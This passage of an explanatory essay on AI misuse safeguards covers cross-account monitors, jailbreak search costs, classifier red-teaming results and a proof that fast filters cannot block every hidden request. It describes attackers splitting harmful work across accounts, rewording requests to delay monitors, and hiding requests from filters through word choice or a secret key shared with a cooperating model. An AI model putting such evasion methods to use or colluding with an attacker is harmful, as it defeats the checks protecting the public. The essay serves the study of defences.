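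The monitors' timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each transcript from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the goal. They limited false positives to 10% and counted a monitor as successful only if its first flag fell inside that stretch. All the monitors did poorly on split requests. This standard is harsh, because a flag that comes too early also stops the attack. But a monitor that flags people before anything harmful has happened will probably annoy many honest users.

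Monitors can also use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier on these activations. It detected 93.1% of harmful chunks of transcript, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, at a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts.

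None of this helps if the attacker opens a new conversation for each request and the monitor starts afresh each time. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore tried a monitor that keeps a record for each user. It saves the 30 requests that look most suspicious and has a language model judge them together. This raised the ranking score from 0.71 to 0.86. Because the monitor saves only the most suspicious requests, an attacker can't push them out of the record with harmless ones. Even so, a large amount of camouflage drove up false positives.

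Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, keeps a checklist instead. Experts list the components that each kind of harmful project requires, and a language model marks the ones a user has obtained in any session. Each component counts only once, whereas a running total would count it every time the user obtained it. Magnet flags the user when the list for any project is complete enough.

The table compares it with two other monitors on 336 cases. The false positive rates are calculated from the reported precision, assuming half the cases were attacks.

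| Monitor | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 1.8% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 3.6% |

A false positive rate of 3.6% would be a serious problem on a large service. If one account in 1,000 belonged to an attacker, Magnet would flag nearly 48 honest accounts for every attacker it caught. Experts also have to think of each kind of project in advance.

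If Magnet recognised every component, it would limit how many each account could gather without being flagged. Suppose a project needs five components and the monitor flags any account that has three. An unflagged account then has at most two, but three such accounts can have all five between them. Isak and Dressman acknowledge this weakness and suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses.

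### Looking for a campaign across many accounts

Attackers have already split up work this way. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets by giving it small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic discovered the attacks by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

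The researchers built a similar attack in which a weaker model planned the work and passed pieces of it to GPT-5.2 through separate accounts. The weaker model solved none of the difficult security exercises by itself and 37% to 40% of them with this help. The researchers' monitor groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, the monitor has a language model check the most suspicious ones together. The table counts a campaign as caught if the monitor blocks any of its requests.

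| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 times the attack traffic | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Looking across accounts helps, but not enormously. According to Brown and colleagues, this advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, and a real service presumably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Testers who knew how an early version of the monitor worked could also delay detection by wording related requests differently. The monitor did also catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same jailbreak from several accounts.

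Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied attackers who copy a model by training a cheaper one on its answers. Here, most answers are of some use by themselves, but the returns diminish. In one test, training on 1,000 answers raised a small model's score on maths problems by 7.5 points, while training on 10,000 raised it by 15.9.

Khilar hid 50 colluding accounts among real chatbot users and assumed that the developer could link accounts only by their requests. On 17 weeks of data reserved for the final test, three monitors that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, the fraud detector FRAUDAR and monitors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing.

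Campaigns that escaped every monitor had to use questions much like those of ordinary users, which made the questions less useful. The best of these campaigns raised the small model's score by 4.4 points, compared with 10.4 for a campaign of the same size that did not try to hide. An attacker who evaded detection therefore gave up at least 58% of the gain. This is one of the few measurements of how much evasion across many accounts reduces an attacker's gain, but it rests on one small model and 400 maths problems. Hiding did not reduce the gain when the model being trained already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format.

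The monitors also had an easier task because the colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that caught them reliably without too many false alarms. Collusion is hard to detect because honest users coordinate too, like the book club that raises FRAUDAR's ceiling or a class of students asking about the same homework. When Khilar simulated a customer running a standard maths test from ten accounts, the three monitors raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks.

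Khilar derives a version of the square-root law for an attacker whose accounts the developer is already watching. If 1.48% of ordinary requests are useful to the attacker, about 291 of the 19,680 requests sent over twelve weeks would be useful anyway, and the attacker can add only about 51 more before an alarm becomes likely.

That limit disappears if the attacker has real customers. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of an operation that forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If such traffic has the same statistical pattern as ordinary users' traffic, no monitor that reads only the requests can tell the two apart. Khilar didn't simulate this case, and forwarded requests may differ from ordinary ones in ways a monitor could use.

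### What the developer cannot see

Even a perfect monitor covers only one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so each developer may see only harmless pieces. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because an attacker can run them privately and leave no record with any developer. In Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' tests, an open-weight model divided the questions and assembled the answers, so the strong model's developer couldn't see the only openly harmful part of the work.

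An attacker may also use somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use the model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A monitor that adds up requests by account would have counted the criminals' requests together with any from the company. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about such cases with authorities and other companies where appropriate, which may help with attackers who move between providers.

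To add up requests, a developer must also store them, but many businesses have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days when it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

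Customers in regulated industries objected, and Anthropic designed a compromise with them. Each customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee reviews them. This should help a bank notice that one of its keys has been stolen. But keeping every customer's records separate presumably makes it harder to spot an attacker who uses stolen keys from several companies. Anthropic also promised eligible customers that it would store none of their data from Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, which leaves a gap in the records.

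OpenAI has taken a different approach to the same problem. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing checks for customers with zero-data-retention agreements judge each interaction individually, and that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September and to publish a technical description.

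Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In a separate study of attack methods, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had identified these accounts. Neither number measures how many attackers spread their requests well enough to escape detection, or how many of the banned accounts belonged to the same people.

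## What else do a language model's safeguards cost the attacker?

An attacker who doesn't want to split a project into harmless-looking requests needs a jailbreak, and somebody has to find one. The search happens only once, but every use of the jailbreak takes more work, such as rewriting the question to fit it and trying again after a block.

If the search takes F hours, each use takes c hours and the attacker uses the jailbreak n times, the average cost of a use is

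F/n + c.

Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 100 hours and each use takes five minutes. The search adds 10 hours per use if the attacker uses the jailbreak 10 times, but only 36 seconds per use if they use it 10,000 times. Those 10,000 uses take another 833 hours in total. Making jailbreaks hard to find therefore most deters people who want a few answers, while the time each use takes matters more for someone who wants thousands.

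The number of uses depends on how many questions the jailbreak works on. A universal jailbreak gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field, such as chemical weapons, but an attacker whose jailbreak works on only one question has to search again for the next. It also depends on how many people share the jailbreak. Once somebody publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no searching.

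Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks has separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique ("discoverability") and how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack ("ease of weaponization"). Another score, for breadth, covers how many different tasks the technique works on.

### How developers train a classifier and set its threshold

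*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains safeguard classifiers. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards then writes many examples of both permitted and forbidden requests and answers.

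A program translates and rewords these examples and formats them like known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the subject even when it is disguised. The developers also add harmless requests to reduce false positives. In this design, one classifier checks the request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model before it finishes.

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat and 5 points on a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

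The resulting system blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more compute. But if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

### What human testers had to spend

Automated attempts don't adapt the way people do, so developers also pay red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of them to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (roughly 3,200 to 7,400, given the uncertainty). None of their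 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have sold it. The payments also came to only about 20 dollars per estimated hour, and a well-funded attacker could offer far more.

Cunningham and colleagues later had red-teamers attack more practical versions, with eight questions instead of ten. The table counts a jailbreak as serious if it drew answers to at least six of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. It lists compute relative to the system in the top row.

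| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The top row is the design from the 2025 paper, set to refuse far less traffic than the prototype. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Some of these attacks disguised the answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. A classifier that reads the request and answer together makes this harder, and the only universal jailbreak found against it took 100 hours.

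The two cheaper systems save money by examining most traffic only briefly. In the cheapest, a probe (a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations) checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. If the original pair of classifiers adds about 24% to the cost of running a model, this system adds less than 1%.

The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the cheapest system and found no universal jailbreak. If they found such jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every 580 hours, they would have only a 5% chance of finding none in that time. The average search by testers like these therefore probably takes longer than 580 hours.

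Other testers may be much faster. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The table is also only weak evidence that the cheapest system is the hardest to break. If red-teamers found serious jailbreaks in it at the same rate as in the third row, they would still have about a 48% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 attempts. The results fit equally well with the cheapest system giving the same protection as the third-row system at an eighth of the cost.

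Discovery times can also mislead because they leave out everyone who failed. The one person who found a serious jailbreak in the cheapest system needed 30 hours, but the group spent nearly 60 times as long in total. An attacker deciding whether to start a search has to consider the chance of failing.

### Has the search become harder?

The best outside evidence comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system in 10 minutes, because a publicly known technique worked. For the later system they had to invent a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours. A beginner could presumably have broken the earlier system almost as quickly as the experts, but would have needed much longer than they did to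 break the later one.

This forty-fold increase comes from comparing only two systems, and the institute found that safeguards vary widely. Some of the newest systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and most were easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. An attacker who can use any of several models will choose the one with the weakest safeguards, so if one company makes its model much harder to break, that attacker may not have to work any harder.

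By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but the next generation may be an exception. Anthropic says that the institute, the US government and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak. In a public bounty, according to SC Media, about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a specific task. An automated attacker that could go back and try again after a block succeeded in 5.4% of cybersecurity tests, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8.

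People disagree about what counts as breaking a model. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed in posts to have obtained useful information from the model on subjects including explosives and cybersecurity. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. A developer that counts only broad, severe jailbreaks will report a longer search for one than a critic who counts any forbidden answer.

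Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released in September, reports 74 hours of attacks by the testing company Trajectory Labs, again with no universal jailbreak. This result is weak evidence by itself, because if a universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find on average, a 74-hour search would miss it almost half the time.

In ten sessions, the testers split a hacking task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions ended with a working attack, and each time a weaker model supplied a part that Fable 5.1 hadn't. Splitting the work, as in the tests in the last section, evidently took less effort than searching for a universal jailbreak.

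The attacker also has to find a new jailbreak if the developer fixes the old one. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities that it was not supposed to identify. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and the developer fixes it after 50 uses, the attacker has spent two hours searching for each use, however many questions the jailbreak could have gotten the model to answer.

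The fix also hurts honest users, because the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests. It was possible only because somebody reported the jailbreak. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly may be able to use it for much longer.

### Accounts, identities and failed attempts

A search for a jailbreak leaves a record of blocked requests. Paid red-teamers can ignore this, but a real attacker may lose the account. Cunningham and colleagues' testers made about 114 attempts an hour against the system that used the least compute, so a 100-hour search at that pace would involve 11,400 attempts. If the classifier blocked half of them and the developer closed an account after 20 blocks, the attacker would use up 285 accounts.

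How much that matters depends on the price of an account, as it does for a fraud ring. At an invented price of one dollar each, the accounts would add 285 dollars to the cost of the search. If each account required a real identity that passed a check and cost 200 dollars, the accounts would add 57,000 dollars, possibly more than the attacker's time is worth. Each check would also be another chance for the attacker to reveal who they are by mistake.

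The attacker can practise on an open-weight model, where no developer records the failures, but that model won't have the classifier the attacker wants to evade. An attacker who tests the real system learns at once what failed, because Fable tells users when it blocks a request and usually passes the request to an older model. In this respect, the attacker is more like a thief testing stolen card numbers than a launderer waiting to hear about a cash deposit.

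Strict thresholds make it harder to ban attackers based on their blocked requests. If a classifier refuses 0.05% of honest requests, an honest person who sends 1,000 a month is blocked about once every two months, so 20 blocks in a week would be very suspicious. But some honest users are blocked far more often than others. When Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, a biologist could have reached 20 blocks in a morning. A wide safety margin stops more harmful requests, but it also produces many blocks that aren't evidence of the user's intentions. A developer that wants to ban attackers has to distinguish requests inside the margin from clearly harmful ones.

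Knowing who sent a request can show whether it is legitimate when the text doesn't. Anthropic points out that breaking into a computer system may be a crime or a security test the owner has paid for, and the request may read the same in both cases. It therefore blocks such work on Fable until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Organisations have to apply to Anthropic for the less restricted Mythos, so an attacker who wants it has to pass as a suitable applicant, steal an account from an approved organisation or recruit somebody who works there.

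Checking a few organisations is much easier than checking everybody. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

### Could a filter guarantee a ceiling?

The hours of searching and the number of accounts lost are measurements, and a cleverer attacker might need less time and lose fewer accounts. An evasion bound would require a proof that no request, however it is worded, gets more than a certain amount of harmful help past the classifier. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that one broad kind of filter can't provide such a guarantee for every model.

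The filter that Ball and colleagues study checks each request and either passes it on to the model or blocks it. It has to let nearly all innocent requests through, has no access to the model's internals, and runs much faster than the model. The speed condition is realistic because developers want filters that add little to their costs. Ball and colleagues also argue that if a filter were as powerful as the model, the developer would have to worry about whether to trust the filter.

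The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a long calculation. The best-known puzzle starts with a number r. The solver squares it, divides by a large number n, keeps the remainder, and repeats this t times. The result,

r^(2^t) mod n,

unlocks the message. Cryptographers assume that a solver has to do all t squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. Whoever made the puzzle chose n by multiplying two prime numbers, and knowing these gives a shortcut. If t is a billion and n is about 600 digits long, making the puzzle takes a few thousand multiplications, while opening it takes a billion.

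In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to open but the filter doesn't. The locked request looks like random digits, which the attacker hides in the choice of words. Wherever several words would fit, the attacker uses the digits to choose one, keeping each word as frequent as it would be in innocent text. This is the nearly perfect hiding that researchers thought unlikely for photographs. A filter that could pick out these requests would in effect have learned something about the locked message without doing the squarings needed to open the puzzle, which the proof assumes is impossible.

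If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a model and a way of writing harmful requests to it that defeats every possible filter of this kind.

Ball and colleagues also consider stronger filters. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can recognise the hidden requests, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. This needs only the weaker assumption that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. Another version uses a public key, which the filter also knows, and assumes that public-key encryption is secure. But both versions require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

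### Which replies hold up

The theorem proves that a model with this weakness can exist, but not that any real model has it. The model in the proof has to extract digits from the wording of a request, solve the puzzle and then obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but argue that weaknesses that seemed artificial in theory have led to real losses, such as a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that took more than 60 million dollars.

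That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that today's models are easy to jailbreak, because the theorem doesn't rule out a bound on one particular model. Neither of the Anthropic studies provides such a bound, however, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

A filter can also read the model's answer. If the answer is in plain text and easy to recognise as harmful, the filter can block it however well the attacker hid the question. Ball and colleagues agree that filtering is trivial in such cases, but they prove that it can't work in every case. Assuming again that time-lock puzzles exist, they show that for any model there is another, about equally fast, that can give harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from the original model's safe ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

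This second theorem seems less relevant to misuse than the one about requests, because an attacker needs an answer they can use, and the harm in the proof can depend on a calculation too long for anybody to carry out. The theorem fits better with advice that has consequences nobody foresees, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. An intermediate case is an answer in a code that the attacker can read but the filter can't. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt when one classifier read the request and answer together, but this measurement doesn't rule out a better code.

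A filter could also rewrite each request before passing it on, which might destroy a message hidden in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails too if the message can survive the rewriting, as a robust watermark would. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built a watermark that provably survives every edit that keeps the meaning, so a thorough enough rewrite might still destroy the message.

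The most promising reply is that a filter can examine the model's activations. The theorems about requests don't cover such filters. To act on a hidden request it has decoded, a model must represent the request somehow in its activations, where a probe might detect it. In tests on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the classifier let through fewer jailbreaks than using either alone.

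Nobody has proved that a low-compute probe can always recognise a harmful request inside a model, and an attacker might find wording that makes the model represent the request in an unfamiliar way. If a filter ran for as long as the model, it could open the time-lock puzzle itself, so the main theorem wouldn't apply to it. But the filter would need about as much compute as the model, and it would still fail if the model shared a secret key with the attacker.

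A developer can guarantee protection against jailbreaks by giving up most of what makes a language model useful. If the system could return only one of 1,000 answers that experts had checked in advance, no jailbreak could extract anything else.
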